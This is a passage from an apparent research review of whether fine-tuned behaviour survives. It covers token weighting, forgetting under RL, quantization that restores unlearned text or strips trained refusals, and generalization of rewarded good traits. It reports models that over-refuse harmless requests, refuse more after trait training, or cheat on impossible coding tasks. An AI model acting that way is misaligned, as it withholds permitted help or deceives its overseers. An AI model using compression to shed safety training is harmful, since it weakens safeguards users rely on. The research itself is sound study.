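Leaving out the rarest 6% of tokens prevented most of the damage. But leaving out the most predictable quarter helped almost as much, and so did leaving out a random quarter, which kept about three quarters of the rare tokens, so rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. The ordinary run was also unusually bad, since it made the model worse at the task it was training on. With Llama 3 8B, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 200 reduced the performance loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% without leaving out any tokens. Masking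 still did slightly better at that rate, with a gain of 1.4%.

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that forgetting comes from "confident conflicts", where the model gives the target token a low probability and is nearly certain of a different one, rather than from low probability alone. They detect this near-certainty using entropy, which is low when one token has most of the probability. In a first experiment, they left out tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and this nearly eliminated forgetting.

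Diao and colleagues' full method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, scaled between 0 and 1. This also gives little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, but those already contributed almost nothing to training. They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model. Each table cell gives the average score before training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after entropy-weighted fine-tuning.

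| Model | General tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 |
| GLM-4, 9B | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 |

The 32B model is the most informative case because it had a lot to learn in mathematics and learned nearly all of it, while losing a third as much on the general tests. DFT, a rival method that weights each token by its probability and so plays down all unlikely tokens, did worse on both counts. It lost 3.0 to 8.4 points on the general tests and left the 32B model at 55.3 in mathematics. Some confident conflicts also contain information the model needs to learn. When Diao and colleagues discarded the lowest-entropy 15% of tokens outright, the 4B model's mathematics score fell to 65.6.

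The method can suppress the behaviour that alignment training is meant to teach. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.99 and the first word of a refusal 0.01, the entropy is so low that the refusal word gets about 2% of its normal weight. Diao and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable where training is meant to override the model's existing predictions. It also shields the model's confident errors from correction.

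Sabbaghi and colleagues looked for a weighting that doesn't throw away new behaviour. Under the RLHF formula, the reward that would bring the model's probability p exactly to the probability e that an expert would give the token is proportional to logit(e) − logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A model that learns from its own samples would collect this reward only with probability p, which gives a weight of p times the reward. Nobody knows e for each token, so they replace it with a constant, 0.93, close to the average probability models give the tokens of their own correct answers:

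```
weight = p · [ logit(0.93) − logit(p) ],   with negative values set to 0
```

InfoSFT gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.29, one at 0.1 gets 0.48, one at 0.001 gets 0.009, and those above 0.93 get none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 52.8% of MATH500 before training. After training on 100,000 mathematics solutions, it solved 69.7% with InfoSFT, 65.4% with DFT and 53.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. In a sweep over learning rates and training lengths on a science task, InfoSFT also had the best trade-off between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities.

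Ordinary fine-tuning worked better when the new behaviour itself depended on very unlikely tokens. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long solutions that enclose the reasoning in special markers, a format the model almost never produced. Two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score on AMC problems, from another American competition, from 43.7% to 52.4%. InfoSFT reached only 47.5%, and DFT lowered the score to 38.1%, because neither learned to produce the markers. On the 2024 AIME, one round of ordinary fine-tuning followed by one of InfoSFT worked best. Within eight attempts, that model solved 50% of the problems, against 43.3% after two ordinary rounds, a difference of only two problems on this 30-problem test.

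The three studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations do. Many unlikely tokens in a worked solution are another writer's phrasing, and a model can learn the mathematics without them. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this with a simple theoretical model in which entirely correct examples cause forgetting because training also fits their style. The markers are different because a model must learn them to produce the new format. The first word of a refusal is more like these markers than like a stray phrase in a solution. A developer who needs the model to produce such a word can use ordinary fine-tuning until it does so reasonably often, then switch to a gentler weighting.

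### Learning from the model's own text

If unlikely tokens cause forgetting, a model should forget less when it trains on text it wrote itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO, which trains a model on its own text, with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs between new skills and old abilities that each method could reach. As the new skill improved, old abilities hardly changed with GRPO but declined with supervised fine-tuning.

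The KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the *new* task predicted forgetting best. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it favours correct answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.001, and otherwise answers wrongly. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions among the right ones, the new model's divergence from the old is log(1/0.401), or about 0.9. If the model is instead fine-tuned on a dataset containing only the third answer and learns to give it every time, it is also always right, but its divergence is 6.9.

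Two further tests support this account. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of reinforcement learning that learns only from successes forgot about as little as GRPO did, so learning from failures does not explain GRPO's low forgetting. In the image experiment, they worked out which correct labels would require the least divergence, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Outside examples can therefore be safe if they stay close to what the model would have done.

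*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with larger models. The table gives the percentage-point change on the new task, then the average change on other tasks. The fine-tuning examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
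| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct replies that the starting model had written, and these models still forgot a great deal. Unlikely tokens alone can't easily explain this forgetting, because the starting model had produced all of that text itself. The result also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B improved by 3.1% on other tasks after training on its own Python solutions. When the model wrote fresh replies at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting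 was mild or absent.

Chen and colleagues add that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a small example using another measure of drift. By that measure, two models had moved almost the same distance from their starting point, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

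### How much depends on the learning rate

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that much of this gap came from training settings. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in several ways at once, so in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed one thing at a time. They trained a small student model to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, either on text the teacher had written or on the student's own. At the lower learning rate, average performance on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whichever model had written the text. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own.

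Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited the earlier experiments in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general knowledge. In that case, with a different learning rate and batch size, ordinary fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task, the model trained with a gentler setting scored 1 point lower on the new skill but 9 points higher on old abilities, so a developer who compared the runs only on the new task would have chosen the one that caused more forgetting.

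They also compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which a model writes its own replies and learns to match the probabilities assigned by a copy of itself that can see the example answer. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, fine-tuning was competitive on science and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. However, *Denser neq Better* reports that a form of self-distillation failed to prevent forgetting.

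The size of each token's push still matters, because the learning rate multiplies it. But Joshi and colleagues trained on outside text with every unlikely token left in, and on two of their three tasks the model learned well and forgot little. Unlikely tokens appear to make forgetting easier to cause by accident, but not unavoidable. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the settings and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning, so the role of on-policy data isn't fully settled.

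### Worse prediction and less variety

Training on unlikely tokens may also weaken the base model's original skill of predicting text by many kinds of people. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on LessWrong in November 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time to questions with many reasonable answers. When asked for a random number up to 100, for example, the model strongly favoured 97. Janus at first attributed this to RLHF, but later added a correction saying that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated highly. The case therefore isn't evidence about RLHF, and since part of the training text came from models, it isn't clear evidence about unlikely tokens either.

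Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained with RLHF were worse than their base models at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. The RLHF models also reused the same phrases across replies to a given prompt, and the researchers interpret these phrases as a sort of outline that keeps a long answer coherent. These models are old, but newer ones show a related effect.

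*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to what people actually did in psychology experiments, using transcripts from 208,021 participants with almost 26 million responses. Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families nearly always predicted people less well than their base models. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small, but the gap for instruction-following Qwen models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

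Developers want part of this. Suppose 70% of people answer a puzzle correctly and a trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Its average log loss as a predictor of people is about 1.39, against 0.61 for a model that gives it 0.70, but it is a much better assistant. Refusals also work better when they vary less than human replies do. Binz and colleagues found that the trained models' top answers also matched people's responses less often, so greater certainty isn't the only cause. Developers could intend that too where people tend to make mistakes, and reasoning tasks had some of the largest gaps.

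The reply works less well for stories, brainstorming or simulated patients, where variety is useful. But training doesn't have to make a model a worse predictor of people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the psychology experiments, and found that fine-tuning improved its predictions of behaviour in *new* experiments by 0.28 standard deviations.

Unlikely tokens also don't seem to be the main cause of lost variety. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that DFT, which favours likely tokens, made the model's outputs almost deterministic, while ordinary fine-tuning kept them varied. Wu and colleagues measured how similar a model's four answers to the same question were. The similarity score rose from about 20 to 40 after fine-tuning, whether or not they left out the unlikely tokens.

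### Whether aligned behaviour is cut off from competence

The strongest form of the worry, dissociation, is that a reply built on unlikely tokens might draw less on the base model's knowledge and skill. Most of the evidence here is about how supervised fine-tuning on outside text about programming, mathematics or science affects a model's other abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the decline came from tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a solution, while scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense were comparatively stable. They suggest that a model may still have the knowledge but be less able to produce it.

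Some of these studies measured aligned behaviour, but only as an existing ability that other training might damage. Chen and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues each included two tests of how models handle harmful requests, and in Joshi and colleagues' study these were among the tests that accounted for most of the decline. Wu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B refused 98.5% of harmful requests before training on Python and 98.8% afterwards. But the models in that test had lost less than 2% on other tasks, so the result doesn't show that refusal survives severe forgetting.

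None of these experiments used unlikely tokens to train a model to be honest or to refuse, and then tested how well it reasoned in those replies. Qi and colleagues came closer when they trained Llama 2 on recovery examples, which barely changed its scores in knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the most direct test of dissociation, which did not involve safety, Sabbaghi and colleagues' model learned to open its replies with a marker it had almost never produced before, and then solved more competition problems than it had in its old format.

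## Whether quantization undoes trained behaviour

Developers often compress a model after they finish training it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory and can run on a laptop or phone. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values. In the simplest method, the software takes a group of weights, sets evenly spaced levels according to the largest weight in the group, and moves every weight to the nearest level:

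```
step = (largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign) / 2^(bits − 1)
rounded weight = step × (weight / step, rounded to a whole number)
```

One way quantization could undo training is by rounding away small weight changes. If training moved a weight from 3 to 5 and quantization rounds to the nearest multiple of 25, both values become 0 and the change disappears. If the same happened throughout the network, the model would behave as it did before training.

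Second, rounding disturbs every weight, including those that training did not change. This slightly shifts the model's scores for every token and can flip a decision when the top scores are close. These flips could go in either direction, whereas rounding back would return a model towards its earlier behaviour.

### Forgotten text that came back

The clearest evidence that rounding can undo training comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods that make the unwanted text less likely while a second term in the loss protects the model's other knowledge. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

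The table shows results for the Harry Potter novels. The recitation score measures how closely the model reproduced the books, and the other score measures related knowledge that it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse to make the text less likely. NPO (negative preference optimization) adapts DPO to use only rejected text.

| Model | Recitation: unrounded / 8-bit / 4-bit | Knowledge to keep: unrounded / 4-bit |
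|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 / 99.0 / 85.3 | 66.9 / 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 / 12.4 / 75.6 | 33.7 / 51.3 |
| NPO with training on related text | 0.4 / 0.9 / 66.0 | 58.6 / 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In the second row, rounding also repaired the damage unlearning had done. The score for knowledge the model was meant to keep rose from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the original model's score after rounding. This is expected if rounding restores most of the old weights, because the side effects of training should then disappear along with its intended effect. Gradient ascent alone withstood rounding only because it had ruined the model.

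Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the quantization step. In their example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8. All weights between −12.5 and 12.5 become 0 with 4 bits, but only those between −0.78 and 0.78 do with 8. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. Its typical learning rate is 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. Rounding to 8 bits can preserve many of these changes, while rounding to 4 bits gives most weights the same value they would have had without unlearning.

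The proposed remedy is a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgetting. For the NPO method in the table, this lowered the 4-bit recitation score from 66.0 to 0.0, but it also lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep from 53.2 to 43.2.

### Why most small changes survive

The step-size argument is too strong, because it implies that 4-bit rounding would erase almost any gentle fine-tuning. A weight has to move by 12.5 to round differently only if it starts at exactly 0. A weight at 12.4 rounds to 0, but if training raises it by just 0.1, it rounds to 25.

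Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, explain the survival of small changes with an old result from signal processing. Suppose a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, and training raises it by a small amount d. It then crosses a boundary with probability d / step, and if it does, its rounded value jumps by a whole step. The average change after rounding is therefore

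```
(d / step) × step = d
```

If training raises a million weights by 1% of the gap between rounding levels each, about 10,000 of them, give or take 100, will round to the next level up. Each of those moves by a full gap, which is 100 times its original change. Rounding therefore erases 99% of the individual changes but preserves their total to within about 1%. This assumes that the weights' positions between levels are random and unrelated to the changes, which Yuan and Yuan treat as a working assumption.

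In the unlearning experiments, the changed weights were not in random positions. Yuan and Yuan trace this to two popular unlearning programs that store weights *during* training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is too small to reach the next value, so the weight rounds back to where it was each time. Near 0.001, the values are only 0.000008 apart, so the same step changes the weight.

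As a result, these programs left 83% to 95% of the weights unchanged. In the program that Zhang and colleagues used, about 99% of the changed weights were between −0.004 and 0.004. Some 4-bit formats round nearly everything in that range to zero or very close to it, which erases the changes.

Yuan and Yuan tested this explanation by changing only how the program rounded weights during training. Stochastic rounding moves each weight up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct, so small steps add up over time. With either kind of rounding, Llama 2 7B trained to forget a set of news articles recited none of the text before compression. After compression to FP4, a common 4-bit format, its recitation score rose to 30.2 with ordinary rounding but only 0.1 with stochastic rounding. By that point in training, both models had forgotten far more than they needed to, so Yuan and Yuan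 repeated the comparison at an earlier point, where the score rose by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and 2.1 with stochastic rounding.

Stochastic rounding also moved the weights further overall, and this alone might have protected the training. Two checks suggest that the size of the changes is only part of the explanation. In the earlier comparison, a run that stored weights in 32 bits made changes only 25% larger than the ordinary run's, and its score rose by just 2.1 points. A second experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model entirely in 32 bits and let training change only about 9% of the weights. FP4 brought back 26.2 points of the forgotten material when these were the weights nearest zero, but none when they were the largest weights or were chosen at random. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both the size and the location of the changes mattered.

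The same thing happened to a trained refusal. Yuan and Yuan trained a small Qwen model to answer 400 harmful requests with a standard refusal, and measured the refusal's probability before and after rounding the weights. The last column gives the share of the weight change that remained after rounding to FP4, measured along the direction training moved the weights.

| Weight storage during training | Unrounded | FP4 | NF4, another 4-bit format | Change surviving FP4 |
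|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6% | 6% | 6% | – |
| 16-bit, ordinary rounding | 91% | 12% | 68% | 24% |
| 16-bit, stochastic rounding | 91% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| 32-bit | 91% | 91% | 91% | 99% |

When the models wrote full replies, the one trained with ordinary rounding refused 99% of the harmful requests before compression and 48% after compression to FP4, while the other two still refused at least 98%. However, before compression all three also refused more than 90% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, because they had learned to repeat a refusal without judging the request.

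All three models had a 6% probability of refusing before training and a 91% probability after it, yet only one lost the behaviour when compressed, so neither probability could have predicted which one would. The models differed in which weights training had changed. This supports the view that the state of the trained model matters more than the probabilities its base model assigned. The experiment also shows that a high probability after training doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will survive compression.

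### Flips where the margin is small

Even if the weight changes survive quantization, rounding error can still flip individual decisions. Shewale and colleagues studied this in reward models, where the margin is the difference between the scores of two replies. They quantized eight reward models to 4 bits, using up to four methods for each, and checked 2,985 pairs of replies.

Rounding changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions, often with little effect on overall accuracy, so a developer who compared only accuracy could miss the changes. In one model, 4% of the decisions flipped, but accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 correct decisions became wrong and 59 wrong ones became correct.

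The noise model treats rounding as a random disturbance with a mean of zero, as in the earlier formula for flips. In all 30 combinations of model and method, at least 89% of the flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical disturbance. The larger models were more stable because fewer of their decisions were this close. For one common method, the share of such decisions fell from 24.9% in a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% in one with 8 billion.

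The formula predicts where flips happen better than it predicts how many there will be. For these reward models, it usually predicted 20% to 45% too many. But one model that judges by answering "A" or "B" flipped on 37.6% of decisions, against a predicted 23.6%, because it also flipped at margins of three to five times the typical disturbance. Counting flips on a few hundred examples predicted the rate on similar data better than the formula did.

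A disturbance with a mean of zero also doesn't explain why flips were mostly harmful or mostly helpful in some tests. When the candidates included persuasive wrong solutions to mathematics problems, one rounding method caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones in the smaller models of one family. Another method caused mostly harmful flips in that family and mostly helpful ones in a second family, so the harm depended on both the model and the rounding method.

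Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found a similar link in instruction-tuned chat models. They compressed ten models in five ways each and compared more than 5 million answers to questions about social bias. For multiple-choice questions, they measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the options. Uncertain answers changed 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. On most datasets, 10% to 20% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with less than 2% of the most confident.

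These flips also tended to cancel out. On one set of conversations, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. Compression to 4 bits caused four to six times as many behavioural changes as compression to 8 bits. Unlike in the study of reward models, larger models had no consistent advantage. However, this comparison counted significant changes in overall scores rather than individual flips.

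Confident answers might also differ from uncertain ones in other ways, such as responding to easier questions. Hua and colleagues therefore used preference training to make a model more uncertain before compression, and its answers then flipped more often. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause flips, although they caution that the extra training may have changed the model in other ways.

### Why audits of refusal disagree

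Refusals are a harder test than multiple-choice questions, because a small change in the first few words can alter the whole reply. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of its original level or improved. The table shows some of these.

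| Model | Format | Text quality | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, accounted for seven of the nine cases. Based on an AI judge's labels, the largest change in refusal rate was 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, but only 2.7 for Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers. The number of bits alone therefore can't explain the damage.

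Other audits, including Prasad and Pal's study of temperature and precision, found little harm at 4 bits. The audits used different models, prompts and formats, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they also don't establish what a developer should expect from a new 4-bit copy.

Kadadekar also looked for signs that would identify the dangerous compressed models. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusal, but this direction barely changed in any compressed model tested, even where refusals had dropped sharply. The wording of the refusals was more informative. Models that refused less often also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, as if they had lost a standard opening. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, but it is only a correlation.

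### Is it the rounding or just the disturbance?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits might weaken refusal because refusal is delicate, in which case any equally large disturbance of the weights might do the same. Or the effect might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Kaya (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository instead of a public registry.

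The experiment had two settings. In one, the researcher supplied the beginning of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued it. In the other, the model received prompts written to get around its safety training and generated the whole reply. An AI judge decided whether each reply complied with the request.

Kaya first checked how much the results varied after compressing the models to 8 bits, which should be harmless. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the first setting, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates stayed about the same. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that compression has damaged safety.

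Quantizing to 4 bits shifted two models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests when the reply had already begun, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the prompts when it chose its own opening, down from 45.0%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either setting.

Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was 19.4 percentage points under human labels, larger than under the AI judge's. But the uncertainty was wide (6 to 33 points), and Kaya was the only person labelling the replies.

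To find out where these shifts came from, Kaya calculated the rounding error of every weight, E, and built new versions of each model with altered errors:

```
new weight = original weight + a × E
```

Setting a to 1 gives the real 4-bit model, and setting it to −1 flips the sign of every error. Other versions shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights or replaced them with random Gaussian noise of the same overall size. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, in the setting where each model had shifted.

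| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and Gaussian errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, 4-bit | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The shuffled and Gaussian versions produced average shifts close to zero. If any disturbance of this size weakened refusal, they should have shifted behaviour in the same direction as the real one. Behaviour also changed almost in proportion to a across reversed, half-sized, full-sized and double-sized errors. This supports Kaya's conclusion that the shifts come from the particular pattern of errors. Even at half size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, but the probability it gave to ordinary replies barely changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the shift.

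The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. The six random versions of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, and the three shuffled ones averaged about half the real shift. Six draws are too few to show the full range of effects a disturbance of this size can have, and neither reversed version on its own differed significantly from the original model.

Still, the experiment offers a good explanation for why audits disagree. Each 4-bit copy of a model has its own pattern of errors, so two copies of the same model can behave differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. Nothing Kaya measured, including the copies' internal activity along the refusal direction, predicted which copies would shift, so a developer has to test each one against the original.

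### Whether rounding brings back the base model

The unlearning and refusal-training experiments show that rounding can return a model to its state just before the most recent training. In the unlearning experiments, that earlier model had already been fine-tuned on the text it was later trained to forget. None of the studies here shows rounding erasing supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning together, which it would have to do to bring back a base model.

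Compression might erase only the safety behaviour added in a late stage of training, leaving the earlier stages in place, if the developer trained that stage with small steps and stored the weights in 16 bits with ordinary rounding. Yuan and Yuan cite other 2026 studies that found frozen weights during reinforcement learning. Larger training systems often avoid this problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

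Kaya's results count against a general return to base behaviour. Base models usually refuse less than trained ones, so a return should make every model more compliant, but Llama became less compliant. The large falls in refusal in Kadadekar's audit could be partial returns, but an unlucky pattern of errors could lower refusal just as much. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two. Yuan and Yuan's measure of how much of a weight change survives could help, but none of these studies applied it to the difference between a chat model and its base.

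These studies also didn't test whether decisions flip more often when the chosen token was unlikely under the base model. Shewale and colleagues and Hua and colleagues related flips to the margin or uncertainty just before compression, not to how likely the decision was before training. Yuan and Yuan's refusal experiment is the closest to such a test. Refusal was rare at the start and still survived 4-bit rounding in two of three versions, so a rare starting point doesn't make a behaviour fragile by itself. The experiment had no version in which refusal was common from the start, so it can't show whether a common starting point would have preserved refusal in the third version.

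Base probability might also affect the two mechanisms in opposite ways. Training has to raise the probability of a rare reply further, and if it does so with larger weight changes, the weights should be less likely to round back to their base values. But if training stops as soon as the reply becomes the model's first choice, its margin over other replies will be small, and rounding error could easily change which reply ranks first. A developer who trains well past that point and stores the weights precisely enough to keep small changes reduces both risks without needing to know the base probabilities.

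## Whether trained behaviour holds in new situations and after further training

Rounding changes a finished model once. While in use, the model also receives requests it wasn't trained on, and developers or their customers often train it again. Either could reveal that behaviour which looked reliable on the training prompts is unreliable.

### Good conduct beyond the training topics

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al.), a broad test of how far trained good conduct spreads. The researchers listed fifteen traits they wanted in a model, such as honesty about uncertainty, openness to correction and caution where a mistake can't be undone. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, from medicine to engineering. Some were about coming off a medication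 safely or rolling out a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and reinforcement learning rewarded replies that met them.

These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary training tasks made up the rest. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on ordinary tasks. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the comparison model 0.41. The harder test used 53 outside evaluations of deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

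Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14, where higher means less cheating. A model whose 5% left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. A model rewarded for showing the traits improved on seven of ten representative evaluations, while a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness didn't improve significantly on any of them.

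Part of the gain came from refusing more. The trait-trained model refused 24% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, against 13% for the comparison model, and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chat. But on prompts both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations. A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. That is less likely in the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' conversations, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain across those 16 was smaller, at 3.6 points.

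The study did not measure how likely the rewarded behaviour was beforehand, under the base model or any later version. Good replies were probably not rare, since the comparison model scored 0.41. The results are good evidence that trained behaviour can carry over to new situations, but they do not show whether behaviour that was unlikely under the base model would too.

The new situations may also be less different from the training situations than they look. Tests of cheating in code and of honesty in medicine could both depend on one general tendency towards honesty, as the persona selection model would predict. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that fine-tuning a broadly misaligned model to behave well failed to generalize beyond chat-like settings.

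### Resistance to harmful prompts and harmful training

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to make the models behave badly by prompting them to play a careless medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt asking for careful advice helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model still responded to instructions.

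The researchers then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell. On every measure, including the one called "misalignment", a higher score means better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
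| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. However, the baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, not the comparison model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Any long run of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to corrupt, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The test is therefore evidence that some trained behaviour lasts, but not that rewarding good traits made it last.

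### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull a model back towards its base model. It calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. A standard coding method uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the method needs to store it.

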